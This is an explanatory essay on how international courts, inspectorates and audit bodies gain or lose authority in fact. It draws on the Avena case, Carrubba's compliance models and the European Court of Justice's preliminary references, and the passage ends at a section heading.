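# How International Oversight Bodies Gain and Lose Authority

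## What authority means for a body that cannot compel

International oversight bodies check whether governments, and sometimes firms or individuals, follow rules that states have agreed on. They include courts, which decide disputes; inspectorates, which visit sites to verify what is there; and audit bodies, which examine accounts, facilities or national systems against a standard. States set up these bodies by treaty, statute or resolution and give them formal powers, but rarely a police force or any other means of making a government obey. What a body achieves depends on whether ministers, judges and officials act on its findings, and they act on some bodies' findings far more than on those of others with similar powers.

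The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in Arusha, Tanzania, both issue judgments that bind the states concerned, but neither can force a government to comply. Alter, Helfer and Madsen report in *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts* (2016) that British authorities were already screening all new legislation in the 1980s to avoid new cases in Strasbourg. The African Court (2025) counts more than 400 decisions since 2006, including orders and advisory opinions, and has found violations by ten states in 84 cases. According to the legal scholar Victor Oluwasina Ayeni, who draws on the Court's status report for 2024, Burkina Faso is the only one of the ten that has fully carried out any of these decisions, and it has done so twice.

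The comparison is rough because the European Court is decades older and the African Court works under restrictions on who may bring a case. Some compliance may also go uncounted, since in most cases the state does not send the African Court the information it requires, as a civil society advocate explains in *20 years of the African Court*. But unreported compliance would have to be very common to close a gap of that size. Other institutions have not made up for the Court's weakness either. In *As it turns 20, the African Court needs more support* (2026), Amnesty International faults the African Union's political bodies, especially its Executive Council, for doing too little to ensure that states act on the judgments.

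### Formal authority and authority in fact

Both courts have formal authority, meaning the powers that a treaty, statute or resolution gives a body. A body's authority in fact is the degree to which those it addresses accept that they must follow its findings and take real steps to do so. Alter and colleagues built their framework around how a body moves from formal authority to authority in fact. They start from the idea that the response to legal authority does not depend on what is ordered. A government accepts a court's authority when it amends a law because the court was entitled to decide and has decided, whatever the government thinks of the reasoning. If it amends the law because it likes the reasoning, it has changed its mind about the law without necessarily accepting the court's authority.

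Under their test, a court has authority only if some audience recognises an obligation to comply with its ruling and takes meaningful action towards giving it full effect. The test is not met when a minister declares a judgment binding and then does nothing, or when a government's conduct just happens to match what the court ordered.

A losing state can recognise a judgment expressly, by promising to comply, or implicitly, by deciding to implement it. Meaningful action can mean paying compensation, revising a law or reopening a trial. Full compliance is enough but not necessary, because a complicated ruling may need the cooperation of a legislature, several ministries and provincial courts, and the framework sets no deadline. People outside the case can also recognise a ruling and act on it. A campaign group, for example, recognises a ruling by invoking it as binding, and acts on it by spelling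 out the steps that the government must take.

The two-part test is less clear-cut if implementing a judgment can itself imply recognition, since an observer must then establish that the judgment caused the government's action and did not merely coincide with it. In practice, this requires evidence of timing or stated reasons, which may not exist when a government complies quietly.

### Five levels

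Alter and colleagues then ask how far acceptance spreads beyond the people in the courtroom. Their examples come largely from other scholars' studies of ten international courts and tribunals.

| Level | Who accepts the rulings | What an observer looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No relevant audience | Violations are common but nobody files a complaint; parties ignore what the court does decide | The East African Court of Justice, as businesses and traders in the region treat it |
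| Narrow | The parties to a dispute | The losing side acknowledges a duty to comply and takes some consequential step | The Caribbean Court of Justice in its early rulings on the law of the Caribbean Community |
| Intermediate | Others in a similar position, and the officials who carry out the rules | Many litigants file; governments change laws to head off a case; lawyers advise clients with the court in mind | Colombian officials anticipating how the Inter-American Court of Human Rights might rule on indigenous land |
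| Extensive | A wider field of lawyers, firms, scholars and campaigners | Textbooks on the case law; a specialised bar; officials who raise the prospect of review when they debate policy | The Andean Tribunal of Justice in disputes over patents and other intellectual property |
| Popular | The general public | Recognition of rulings well beyond the legal world; the framework sets out no detailed indicators | No international court so far; arguably the highest courts of Germany and the United States |

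A court moves from narrow to intermediate authority when it begins to matter to people who have never appeared before it. That step depends on the officials, judges and agencies inside states who can put a body's findings into effect, whom Alter calls compliance partners. A judge in The Hague, for example, must rely on a judge in Oklahoma to reopen a trial there. The legal scholar Ginsburg likewise attributes the effect of human rights tribunals almost entirely to their interaction with national legal orders. He concedes that an international court can do little on its own against an unwilling government.

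### Avena: authority without full compliance

Alter and colleagues explain their test with a case that is awkward because the losing state has never fully complied. In March 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled for Mexico against the United States in *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, authorities who arrest a foreigner must tell him that he may contact his consulate. American authorities had violated the consular rights of 51 Mexicans on death row. The ICJ ordered the United States to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, but let the country choose the means.

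American officials responded to the ruling in conflicting ways. Although the federal government disagreed with it, President George W. Bush directed state courts on 28 February 2005 to give effect to the judgment in the 51 cases. In March the government announced that it had withdrawn its consent to ICJ jurisdiction over future disputes about the Convention. Texas resisted, and its governor, Rick Perry, said that the court had "no standing in Texas", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. criticized for executing Mexican in ’08*. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that the judgment bound the United States internationally but had no direct force in domestic law, and that the president could not give it that force by memorandum.

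Mexico returned to the ICJ, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to ensure that five of the men were not executed before their cases had received review. Texas executed one of them, José Medellín, three weeks later. In its *Judgment of 19 January 2009* the ICJ found unanimously that the United States had breached the July order, and added that obstacles in domestic law did not release it from the original judgment. The American lawyers had not disputed that the original judgment was binding, and had told the court that it imposed an obligation of result, meaning that even serious efforts would not satisfy it unless they achieved the required outcome.

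Those efforts produced little. In 2009 the ICJ refused to give Mexico the interpretation of the *Avena* judgment it had requested, with only Judge Sepúlveda-Amor voting against the refusal. He also argued that the United States had failed to comply within a reasonable time, and quoted Mexico's count that at least 33 of the 51 had sought review and one had received it. Texas had executed six of them by November 2018, according to Mexico's Foreign Ministry (2018), which protested after the sixth execution. Texas executed Humberto Leal García in 2011 even though the US government opposed it, according to Amnesty International's *Texas defies world court order and executes*.

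No prisoner whose case was before the ICJ was executed between January 2003, when Mexico sued, and August 2008. Babcock, who represented Mexico and several of the prisoners and says she is not an objective observer, credits this to American compliance with the ICJ's interim order. In *The Limits of International Law* (2012) she also counts two death sentences that were lifted in direct response to the final judgment, including that of Osbaldo Torres, which Oklahoma commuted within weeks. The list of outcomes in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Foreign Nationals* (2025) includes a later, third case. Nevada's supreme court relied on *Avena* in 2012 when it ordered a hearing for Carlos Pérez Gutiérrez, and in 2020 it upheld the reversal of his death sentence because the consular violation had deprived him of an effective defence. The same list shows that Carlos Avena, whose name the case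 bears, was resentenced to life without parole in 2020, but his case is not evidence of the ICJ's authority because the ground was his trial lawyer's failure to present mitigating evidence.

For Alter and colleagues, Bush's directive passes both parts of the test because it recognised the obligation and was a consequential step towards meeting it, even though the Supreme Court later struck it down. A sceptic can fairly reply that this sets a very low bar for authority. The best answer is that the case involved several audiences that behaved differently. The ICJ had narrow authority with the federal executive and a few state courts and officials, but none with the government of Texas, which held the prisoners whose lives were at stake. A single verdict on whether "the United States" complied would hide where the obstacle lay.

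Authority of this kind also falls well short of power, which Alter and colleagues treat separately. They call a court powerful only if its authority reaches at least the intermediate level across many subjects and most member states. The Andean Tribunal has extensive authority in intellectual property but at best narrow authority over the rest of its jurisdiction, so by this measure it is weak, even though it works very well in intellectual property.

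### Why the levels do not form a ladder

The framework does not require a court to win over litigants first, then officials, then the wider legal world, though some courts do follow that order. Each audience has its own reasons for accepting a ruling and faces different consequences for doing so. A law professor risks nothing by treating a judgment as binding, but the government that lost may have to free a prisoner or repeal a popular law.

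The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocities, has extensive authority among specialists in criminal law but often cannot obtain custody of the people it has indicted. A state that was not a party to a case may also accept a ruling that the losing state rejects. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners, the British government publicly rejected the judgment, while Ireland changed its own law in response. A court's authority can also vary by field. The East African Court of Justice had no authority among traders but was building a following among human rights lawyers and activists, some of whom sue mainly to shame their governments and do not count on compliance.

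Authority in fact consists of what audiences do, so it lasts only as long as they keep doing it. A change of government or a string of unwelcome rulings can turn an audience away even when the treaty text stays the same. Alter and colleagues rate the Inter-American Court's authority in Venezuela as between narrow and none, after President Hugo Chávez's government had fought its judgments and the country had, in 2013, left both the American Convention on Human Rights and the court's jurisdiction. They also saw signs that the European Court of Human Rights might be losing extensive authority in some member states.

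### Authority and legitimacy

Whether a body has authority is a separate question from whether it deserves to be obeyed. Legitimacy can mean the belief that a body has the right to rule, or a moral justification for that right. Alter and colleagues leave both senses out of their definition of authority, partly for convenience, because an observer can record what a ministry does but not what its officials privately believe. They also argue that international courts' right to rule is less open to dispute than that of many other institutions, since states have usually consented to it.

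Birgit Peters and Johan Karlsson Schaffer, scholars of international authority, give the strongest reason for defining authority separately from legitimacy. If the definition of authority included legitimacy, a body that gained authority would automatically gain legitimacy, and nobody could describe a body that is both obeyed and resented. Such bodies exist, and they are often the ones that provoke resistance. The reverse also happens when governments ignore a court that follows fair procedures and reasons carefully.

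*Avena* shows the advantage of measuring authority without considering motives. The US government's filing of February 2005, which Fox News (2015) quotes, justified compliance by the protection of American citizens abroad, the conduct of foreign relations and a commitment to the rule of law. Outsiders cannot know how much each reason weighed, but they can apply the test without knowing. The drawback is that a government that complies from conviction looks the same under this measure as one that complies because it currently needs foreign aid, even though the second is much more likely to stop when its circumstances change. Predicting whether authority will last therefore requires considering motives.

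### Courts, inspectorates and audit bodies

Alter and colleagues designed their test for courts, which produce an unusual kind of decision. A court hears a claim that someone has broken the law, decides it by reasoned argument under fixed procedures, and issues a judgment that the parties have a legal duty to follow.

An inspectorate verifies facts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency establish whether nuclear material is where a government has declared it to be, and whether any is missing. The state's main duty, which comes earlier than in court proceedings, is to admit the inspectors and declare its material truthfully. Other bodies largely decide how to respond to a bad finding, in this case the Agency's governing board and, if the board refers the matter, the UN Security Council.

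An audit body gives an opinion on compliance, such as whether a set of accounts is reliable or whether a country's aviation regulator meets the international standard. The European Court of Auditors, which has no judicial powers, gives such an opinion each year on the European Union's accounts. Auditors usually recommend corrections, but they cannot order them.

These differences form part of a body's status, meaning its overall legal position: its founding instrument, jurisdiction, powers, permanence and rank among other institutions. One part of a body's status can change without the others. When the United States withdrew its consent to ICJ jurisdiction over consular disputes, the court lost jurisdiction over future cases of that type but kept the power to interpret its past judgments, because that power rests on its own Statute. Status and authority in fact can also move in opposite directions.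 The United States reduced the court's jurisdiction within days of the president's order to carry out its *Avena* judgment.

If the test were applied to auditors unchanged, nearly all of them would fail at the first step, because an opinion creates no obligation to comply that anyone could recognise. The relevant obligation is instead to open the books, answer the findings and treat the underlying standard as binding. Meaningful action then means correcting the fault, or adopting a plan with deadlines and meeting them. The compliance partners also change, to include parliaments that vote budgets, regulators that license airlines and banks that decide whom to deal with.

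Two indicators of a court's authority do not work for inspectorates and auditors. The first is a growing number of complaints, which suggests that a court is gaining authority because litigants choose to come. Many auditors pick their own targets, so a full programme of audits shows only that they have enough staff to carry it out. The second is compliance with rulings. The losing party in a court case always has something to do, but a clean audit or inspection requires no action, so years of good reports may reflect either real discipline or a body that nobody lets near the problem. Better evidence of an inspectorate's or auditor's authority is whether a government opens a site or a ledger that it would rather keep closed, and what it does after an unfavourable report.

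## Why a run of accepted decisions can build authority

A new oversight body has no record, and governments lose little by ignoring it. Yet some bodies have gained enough authority that officials rewrite laws to avoid an adverse ruling. Alter (2011), in *The Evolving International Judiciary*, attributes such growth to practice over long periods and does not consider it inevitable. She counted 25 permanent international courts operating by the end of 2009, which had together issued more than 24,000 binding rulings in cases against states or international organisations. The two big European courts had issued most of these. The Andean Tribunal of Justice came next with 1,786, while the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had issued 193. Many other courts had hardly any cases, although their treaties gave them much the same powers as the busy ones.

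Formal powers therefore cannot explain the difference. Scholars have looked instead at what governments gain from the wider agreement, the people inside each state who benefit from a court, judges' caution, and precedent.

### What a government stands to lose

The political scientist Clifford Carrubba modelled governments' behaviour in 2005, and *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel 2013) restated and extended the model. It starts from agreements that each government wants the others to keep but has reasons to break itself. In trade, for example, a country gains when a partner lowers its barriers, because its exporters sell more, but lowering its own barriers brings political trouble from the industries that lose protection. Each government does best when only the other opens its market, so if they deal with each other only once, neither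 opens. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, each can respond to a breach by withholding cooperation later, and that prospect can keep both to the agreement.

The following example simplifies this reasoning and is not Carrubba's own model. Suppose a court rules against a government, and obeying would mean a one-time loss of c for that government. The regime is worth b to it in every period, and if it refuses to obey, the other members exclude it permanently from the next period. The government gives a benefit in the next period a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, a benefit in the period after that a weight of δ², and so on. By refusing, it would lose δb + δ²b + δ³b + …, which adds up to δb/(1−δ). It obeys if c is no larger than that sum.

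With b = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9, so the government will accept a ruling that causes it a loss of up to nine times the benefit it gets from the regime each period. At δ = 0.5, the limit is 1. A minister who expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the regime will last, has a low δ. If δ stays at 0.9 and b rises to 1.5, the limit rises to 13.5.

A new court might have three cases in which the government would lose 2, 5 and 12 by obeying, with b = 1 and δ = 0.9. If the court starts with the case at 12, the government refuses and leaves the regime. If it starts with the other two, the government obeys both times. If the regime has meanwhile become worth 1.5 per period, perhaps because exporters have built businesses on the open market, the government will then obey the ruling at 12 as well. Where δ is 0.5, the government would refuse even the ruling at 2, so a body whose survival is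 in doubt may have to begin with decisions that governments lose almost nothing by obeying.

This supports taking hard cases late, but only if the earlier cases raise b or δ. The formula does not include past compliance, so a government that has obeyed twenty easy rulings faces the same limit in the twenty-first case as in the first unless b or δ has risen. On this account, a run of accepted decisions builds authority by making the regime more valuable or more likely to last. If the easy cases do neither, a government that would have refused the hard ruling at the start will still refuse it.

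### How Carrubba's model differs

In Carrubba's model, a government's cost of complying changes from one period to the next, for example after a surge of imports or before a close election, and only that government knows how high it is. When the cost is very high, the other members may prefer to tolerate a breach, because each may need the same leniency later. They want a government to comply only if the total benefits to members exceed the total costs. With two governments and b = 1, they want compliance only up to a cost of 1, even though the threat of permanent exclusion in the simplified example could make a government comply at a cost of up to 9.

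Punishment is also temporary. The offender must keep the rules for a set number of periods while the others do not, and then normal cooperation resumes. The others punish a government only if someone sues it, the court rules against it, it refuses to obey, and it has failed to convince them that its costs were exceptional.

The court helps governments get information. A lawsuit alerts those that were not watching to a possible breach, which can be hard to spot. For example, Germany could respect a cap on wine tariffs but still use a health standard to keep out French wine. Once a case is filed, other governments submit briefs for one side or the other. The defendant tries to persuade them, partly in private, and its efforts reveal how much it has at stake. The judges see the briefs but not the private lobbying. They rule against the defendant only if they think it is likely enough to obey,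 because an ignored ruling damages the court.

Such a court can hold governments to bargains that they still want kept, but it cannot push its own agenda beyond that. The model implies that judges should rule against a government more readily when other governments have filed briefs against it, and hold back when governments are united against the court. *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* (Staton and Moore, 2011) cites evidence that the European Union's court is more likely to defer to governments when they could plausibly override it.

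In this account, nothing makes the court stronger over time. Carrubba's second model, from 2009, allows the court to grow stronger by including the public. As Staton and Moore summarise it, the judges challenge a government only when obedience would benefit the public overall. After enough such cases, people come to prefer regular control by judges to a government that picks which rulings to follow. Voters who hold that view can punish a government for refusing to comply, even when they dislike the ruling. Governments did not face this risk when the court was new.

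The threat from other governments works best where they can retaliate in kind. They may close their markets to exporters from a country that loses a trade case, but mistreating their own prisoners would do little to hurt a government that loses a case about torture. For human rights courts, most of the pressure therefore has to come from elsewhere, much of it from inside the losing state.

### Allies inside the state

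Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli argued in 1993 that the European Union's court had gained its power by working with national courts. In 1997, Burley, now writing as Anne-Marie Slaughter, and Laurence Helfer extended the idea to other international courts. All three treat a state as a collection of people with different interests, some of whom benefit from a strong international body. Litigants can win remedies that their own legislature denies them. A junior judge who applies international law can reach a result that a higher court at home would have blocked. An agency under pressure from a minister can point to an outside rule.

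Alter and Helfer (2009) call such people "compliance constituencies" in *Nature or Nurture*. They compare the European Union's court with the Andean Tribunal and argue that judges are more likely to extend the law when these groups support them.

This account explains better than the repeated game why past decisions matter. Each decision that national judges put into effect gives more lawyers a reason to learn the law and more clients a reason to sue. It also makes refusal harder to defend, because a government has more trouble telling its voters that a foreign tribunal got the law wrong once its own courts have adopted the ruling. If the theory is right, authority should grow unevenly, first in the fields and countries that have organised litigants and willing judges. The Andean Tribunal fits that pattern, with extensive authority in intellectual property and little elsewhere.

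Litigants can also keep a court from building authority by not bringing cases. Carrubba and Gabel point out that suing takes time and money, so litigants who want a remedy sue only if there is a fair chance that they will win and that the government will obey. If nobody expects governments to obey a court, it receives few cases and has few chances to show that they will. Campaigners who sue for publicity are an exception, and a young court may depend on them for its first cases.

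Staton and Moore question the whole approach because national courts, like international ones, have no armies and depend on the governments they judge to carry out their decisions. When Germany's constitutional court ordered crucifixes out of classrooms, some Bavarian schools reportedly hung them in rooms that had none before. Saying that an international court is strong where national courts are strong doesn't explain how national courts became strong, and it offers little help to a body working among states with weak courts.

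### Restraint and reputation

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that governments comply with rulings partly to protect their reputation for keeping their word, so that others will believe their promises in the next negotiation. A court also has a reputation for issuing decisions that governments obey, and every open refusal weakens it by showing other governments that refusing is possible. Judges who know this will be careful about what they order.

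The standard example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down federal statutes but decided the case in the administration's favour, so the president had nothing to defy. Ginsburg finds that new courts often work this way, establishing a principle that may matter a great deal later without requiring anything painful of the government now. The legal scholar Hartley describes a more gradual version, in which a court announces a new doctrine, qualifies it with exceptions, and may even find a reason not to apply it to the current case. In later cases the judges can treat the doctrine as established.

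Politicians often let this happen because they plan over shorter periods than judges do. Alter, whose work Staton and Moore review, argues that European politicians cared about the next election, while judges were willing to wait for results as long as doctrine moved in their direction. In the worked example's terms, the court keeps c low while it waits for b and δ to rise.

Judges can also influence how much public attention their decisions get. Public pressure protects a court only if people learn that the government has ignored it. Staton has argued that judges seek publicity where political conditions favour them and avoid it where attention would only expose their weakness. Dothan (2024), in *Social networks and the impact of the European Court of Human Rights*, adds that a court's ability to secure compliance depends on the structure of the social network around it. On that view, one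 court could secure more compliance than another with equally careful judges because its supporters are better connected.

Restraint has limits as a strategy. A court that must hear every admissible complaint cannot put off the dangerous ones. Its judges can still soften the remedy or decide on narrow grounds, but then litigants with good claims get less than they are legally entitled to. If judges do this for too long, governments may learn that the court backs down under pressure. A record of compliance also builds less authority when none of the decisions were hard to obey.

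### Precedent

An earlier decision can also support the next one more directly, because judges cite it. Lupu and Voeten (2011), in *Precedent in International Courts*, studied why the European Court of Human Rights cites its own case law so often. They propose that the citations are meant partly for national judges, who have to be persuaded that a judgment is legitimate before they will apply it. A judgment that rests on a line of earlier ones looks like settled law, so a national judge can follow it without seeming to defer to the personal preferences of a few judges in Strasbourg.

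To test this, Lupu and Voeten treated the court's judgments as a network in which each citation links a later judgment to an earlier one. If the court cites past judgments to show that the law is the same for everyone, its citations should depend on the legal issue and not on which country is accused. Lupu and Voeten found that they did. They also found that the court took more care to ground a judgment in its case law when it had the most to gain from persuading national judges.

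The result fits the theory, but it concerns how the court writes. It does not show that national judges were persuaded, or that well-anchored judgments were more likely to be carried out than poorly anchored ones.

*Adjudicating National Contexts*, a later study by Esmark, Olsen and colleagues, mapped the citations in all the court's Chamber judgments (those of its ordinary panels of judges) from 1998 to 2018. It found that the case law is partly split into strands, in which the court reuses particular arguments against the same state without applying them to others. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, since citations may mostly follow the issue while some arguments are used only against one country. But the more separate the strands are, the less the court can build on a long run of accepted judgments against one state when it judges another.

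Precedent can also work against a court that relies on restraint, because a lenient decision made to avoid a confrontation becomes part of the case law, and the next government will cite it.

### Posner and Yoo against independent courts

Eric Posner and John Yoo disputed the assumption behind all of this, that a court is better off as it becomes stronger and freer. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), they argued that the only effective international tribunals are dependent ones, meaning temporary panels whose judges governments control closely through reappointment or the threat of retaliation. In their view, tribunals that resemble national courts endanger cooperation because independent judges may follow their own ideals or the interests of other states. They expected governments that lose confidence in the judges to stop using the tribunal or obeying it.

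Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that both the theory and the evidence were faulty. They proposed what they call constrained independence. Governments set up independent tribunals because a promise is more credible when someone they do not control will judge whether they have kept it. They then constrain the judges by subtler means, through rules on appointment and jurisdiction before a case arises, and through budgets, the threat of removal or non-compliance afterwards. Alter, who compares international judges to trustees, makes the related point that governments would destroy the credibility they created the court to gain if they openly pressured the judges.

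Governments' choices give the reply some support. According to Alter, four of the seven international legal systems that existed in 1985 let states decide whether to accept jurisdiction. By the end of 2009, 21 of 25 permanent courts had compulsory jurisdiction, and 20 allowed private parties or other non-state actors to bring cases. Governments would probably not keep choosing this design if it reliably harmed them. Still, governments can create a court without obeying it, and several of these courts have hardly been active enough to provide evidence for either side.

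The line between dependent and independent courts is also less clear than Posner and Yoo's argument requires. The European Court of Human Rights is ordinarily considered independent, yet Voeten found that its judges favored the state that appointed them more if they stood to lose more income by leaving the bench. Staton and Moore discuss this finding and also note that nobody had adequate data to compare compliance across courts systematically. Constrained independence therefore seems to describe international courts better, but neither side has shown that independence itself raises or lowers compliance.

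In Carrubba and Gabel's model, judges want to apply the rules more widely than governments do, but they still help governments cooperate because they hold back when they expect a refusal. Posner and Yoo's worry still applies to a court whose judges misread the governments or decline to hold back, because governments will then refuse its decisions, as Posner and Yoo predicted.

### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

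If judges and litigants both avoid cases that a government would ignore, compliance in the remaining cases will be high whether or not the court has much influence. Carrubba and Gabel illustrate this with invented numbers for one government with one hundred obligations.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Obligations | 100 |
| Obligations the government violates | 90 |
| Violations for which it would obey an adverse ruling | 5 |
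| Violations for which it would defy one | 85 |
| Violations that litigants do not bring to court because they expect defiance | 80 |
| Cases that reach the court | 10 |
| Cases the court decides for the government because it expects defiance | 4 |
| Rulings against the government | 6 |
| Rulings the government obeys | 5 |

The government has corrected five of ninety violations. But it loses most of its cases and obeys five of the six rulings against it, so an observer who saw only the court's records would conclude that the court was powerful.

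Cases that stay out of court because a government might defy the ruling are hard to detect. In 2003 France began to bail out Alstom, an engineering company with about 30,000 employees there, without consulting the European Commission, which EU law required it to do. The Commission declared the plan illegal but approved a version of the rescue in May 2004, when the first round of support was nearly over. It never took France to court. Carrubba and Gabel suggest that the Commission may have feared France would ignore a judgment, though they offer this only as a plausible explanation. Whatever the reason, the court issued no ruling for France to defy, so the episode doesn't count against it in compliance statistics.

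Settlements pose a similar problem, because when a dispute ends before trial, it is hard to tell whether the government gave way or the other side gave up. Fjelstul and Carrubba make this point in *The Politics of International Oversight*, for which they collected more than 13,000 of the Commission's infringement cases.

Even a complete record of rulings would not settle the question of motive that *Avena* raised. Staton and Moore would call a court powerful only if governments carry out decisions they dislike (effectiveness) and its judges decide as they honestly read the law (autonomy). A court can therefore have a perfect compliance record without being powerful, if it orders only what governments were ready to do anyway.

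Briefs from other governments can help distinguish deference to the law from fear of retaliation, because they show in advance which side those governments would support in a confrontation. If a government obeys a ruling against it even though most others backed it, fear of retaliation is a poor explanation. If judges rarely rule against governments with such backing, or those governments usually disobey when they lose, the court is probably operating within limits its members set.

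## The Court of Justice of the European Union: authority through national judges

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the highest court on questions of European Union (EU) law. About two-thirds of its new cases are preliminary references, in which a national judge asks the Court how to interpret EU law and then uses the answer to decide the case. The Court received 14,699 references between 1961 and 2025, compared with 4,210 actions against member states for allegedly breaking EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*.

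### How a reference works

The most famous early reference began as a dispute over a customs bill. In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged 8 per cent duty. The company objected that the rate had been 3 per cent in 1958, when the treaty founding the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's forerunner, took effect. Article 12 of that treaty forbade members to raise duties on trade with each other. The company appealed to the Tariefcommissie, a Dutch tribunal with the final say in such cases.

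The tribunal suspended the case in August 1962 and asked the Court whether a company could rely on Article 12 in a national court and, if so, whether the 8 per cent duty was an unlawful increase. Any national court may ask such questions, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must generally do so. The Court's registrar sent the questions to the parties, the member states and the Community's executive, the European Commission, all of which could submit comments. An Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises the judges in public, then gave his opinion.

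The Court answered in February 1963, but did not decide what the company owed. It explained that moving a product into a more heavily taxed category counts as an increase in duty, and left the Dutch tribunal to find out which rate had applied in 1958. Because a national judge issues the final order in a reference, a government that wants to defy the order has to disobey one of its own courts. The Court also declines to examine why a judge has asked a question, so a junior judge can refer a case that superiors would rather keep in the national courts.

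### What the governments argued

Three governments opposed the company, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) summarises their arguments. The Dutch government argued that only the Commission or another member state could bring an alleged breach before the Court, using the treaty's procedure for doing so. It said that letting companies do this through a reference from a national court would weaken the accused state's legal protection and might make states less willing to cooperate. Belgium argued that the conflict between two treaties in Dutch law was for Dutch judges to resolve. Germany maintained that Article 12 bound only governments, so a German law that broke it would still be valid in Germany. The Advocate General also advised that the article imposed a duty only on states.

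The Court disagreed with all of them. It pointed out that the treaty's preamble refers to peoples as well as governments, and that the reference procedure implies that people can invoke Community law before national judges. Article 12 was also a clear prohibition that required no further legislation. The Court concluded that the article had direct effect, meaning that individuals can rely on it in national courts. It added, as a practical reason, that "the vigilance of individuals" would supplement supervision by the Commission and the member states.

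The treaty did not require this answer. A treaty could include a reference procedure and still leave each country's constitution to determine who may invoke the treaty. Using archives, Rasmussen (2014), in *Revolutionizing European law*, traced the Court's approach back to the Commission's legal service and its head, Michel Gaudet. Gaudet had considered leaving direct effect to national courts, but expected them to give conflicting answers. He had also considered treating the treaty as binding only on states, but then the Commission would have had to do all the enforcement. He preferred that the Court decide which provisions had direct effect, and that those provisions take priority over national law. Two judges who joined the Court in 1962, Robert Lecourt and Alberto Trabucchi, made it more receptive to such ideas. Rasmussen calls the judgment a revolution, but reports that the legal scholar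 Joseph Weiler thinks ordinary treaty interpretation could have led to the same result.

The 1963 judgment established direct effect but left open whether treaty law or national law prevails when they conflict. The Court answered that question in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who held shares in an electricity company that Italy had nationalised, refused to pay a small bill to the new state utility. Earlier that year, Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled that a later Italian statute prevailed over the treaty. The Italian government therefore argued that the Milan magistrate had to apply the nationalisation law and had no reason to consult the Court of Justice.

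The Court replied that national law could not override Community law, because otherwise the treaty would mean different things in different countries. This principle is called supremacy, or primacy. But the Court did not strike down the nationalisation. It held that only some of the treaty articles Costa relied on gave rights to individuals, and it returned the dispute over his bill to the magistrate. The ruling gave Italy little to defy, and its main claim would matter in later cases.

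### The lawyers behind the early references

Costa's unpaid bill was a deliberate test case. *The Ghostwriters* (2022), by the political scientist Tommaso Pavone, describes many more, drawing on interviews and archival research in Italy, France and Germany. It describes a small group of lawyers who looked for clients willing to break national rules that conflicted with European law, then persuaded judges to refer the resulting cases. The lawyers often drafted the questions, which the judge then sent to Luxembourg under the national court's name.

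According to the theory of domestic allies, national judges should welcome a procedure that gives them power over their own governments. Pavone found that many resisted it because they knew little European law, had heavy caseloads and saw no benefit to their careers. The lawyers he interviewed may have overstated their part, since people tend to remember their own role as decisive. But Rasmussen independently found that advocates from the Dutch association for European law brought the first cases on Article 12. German and Dutch courts sent 52 of the 75 references in the 1960s, while Italian courts sent three, so the early supply of references depended on a few places.

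### How national high courts came round

Direct effect and supremacy had little force until national high courts accepted them, which took decades. In 1974, in the first of two decisions known as *Solange* ("as long as"), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that it would check Community measures against German constitutional rights as long as the Community lacked a comparable catalogue of rights. It found no violation in that case. Over the following years, the Court of Justice developed its own case law on fundamental rights. In the second *Solange* decision, in 1986, the German court agreed not to use its power of review as long as the Court of Justice's protection of rights remained broadly equivalent to Germany's. It also held that a German court could violate a litigant's constitutional rights by arbitrarily refusing to refer a question to the Court of Justice.

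In France, the highest civil and criminal court accepted supremacy in 1975, but the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, did not do so until *Nicolo* in 1989. A voter had challenged the European Parliament elections because people in France's overseas territories had taken part. For the first time, the Conseil d'État tested a French statute against the older EEC treaty. It found them compatible and rejected the challenge, so the government lost nothing when the court changed its position.

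Much more was at stake in the British case. In 1988 Parliament passed a law to keep Spanish-owned fishing boats from using British quotas, and the owners, including a company called Factortame, sued. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, believed that English law did not allow it to suspend an Act of Parliament. It referred the question to the Court of Justice, which replied in June 1990 that a national judge must set aside any rule that prevents temporary protection of Community rights. The Lords then suspended the disputed parts of the Act.

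These courts accepted the practical result of *Costa* but not its reasoning. French judges relied on an article of the French constitution about treaties, the House of Lords on the 1972 Act that took Britain into the Community, and the German judges on a constitutional clause allowing the transfer of powers. Gaudet had wanted the authority of European law to rest on the treaty as the Court interpreted it. The high courts instead kept the right to decide how far their own constitutions allowed that authority to go, and the later refusals came from that reservation.

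The number of references grew throughout this period.

| Period | References | Average per year | Member states at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–69 | 75 | 8 | 6 |
| 1970–79 | 666 | 67 | 9 |
| 1980–89 | 1,255 | 126 | 12 |
| 1990–99 | 2,161 | 216 | 15 |
| 2000–09 | 2,463 | 246 | 27 |
| 2010–19 | 4,738 | 474 | 28 |
| 2020–25 | 3,341 | 557 | 27 |

Enlargement accounts for only part of the increase. The average number of references per member state rose from between one and two a year in the 1960s to about 21 in the 2020s. National courts also tend to make more references the longer their country has been a member, according to Ovádek's *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union*, and EU law now covers far more subjects. The increase therefore reflects both the growth of EU law and more judges willing to refer questions.

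Constitutional courts rarely use the preliminary reference procedure. Germany's has made two references and Poland's one, although German courts as a whole have made 3,206. A constitutional court that refers a question to the Court of Justice puts another court above itself on that point, whereas trial judges already have courts above them.

### Does the Court bend to governments?

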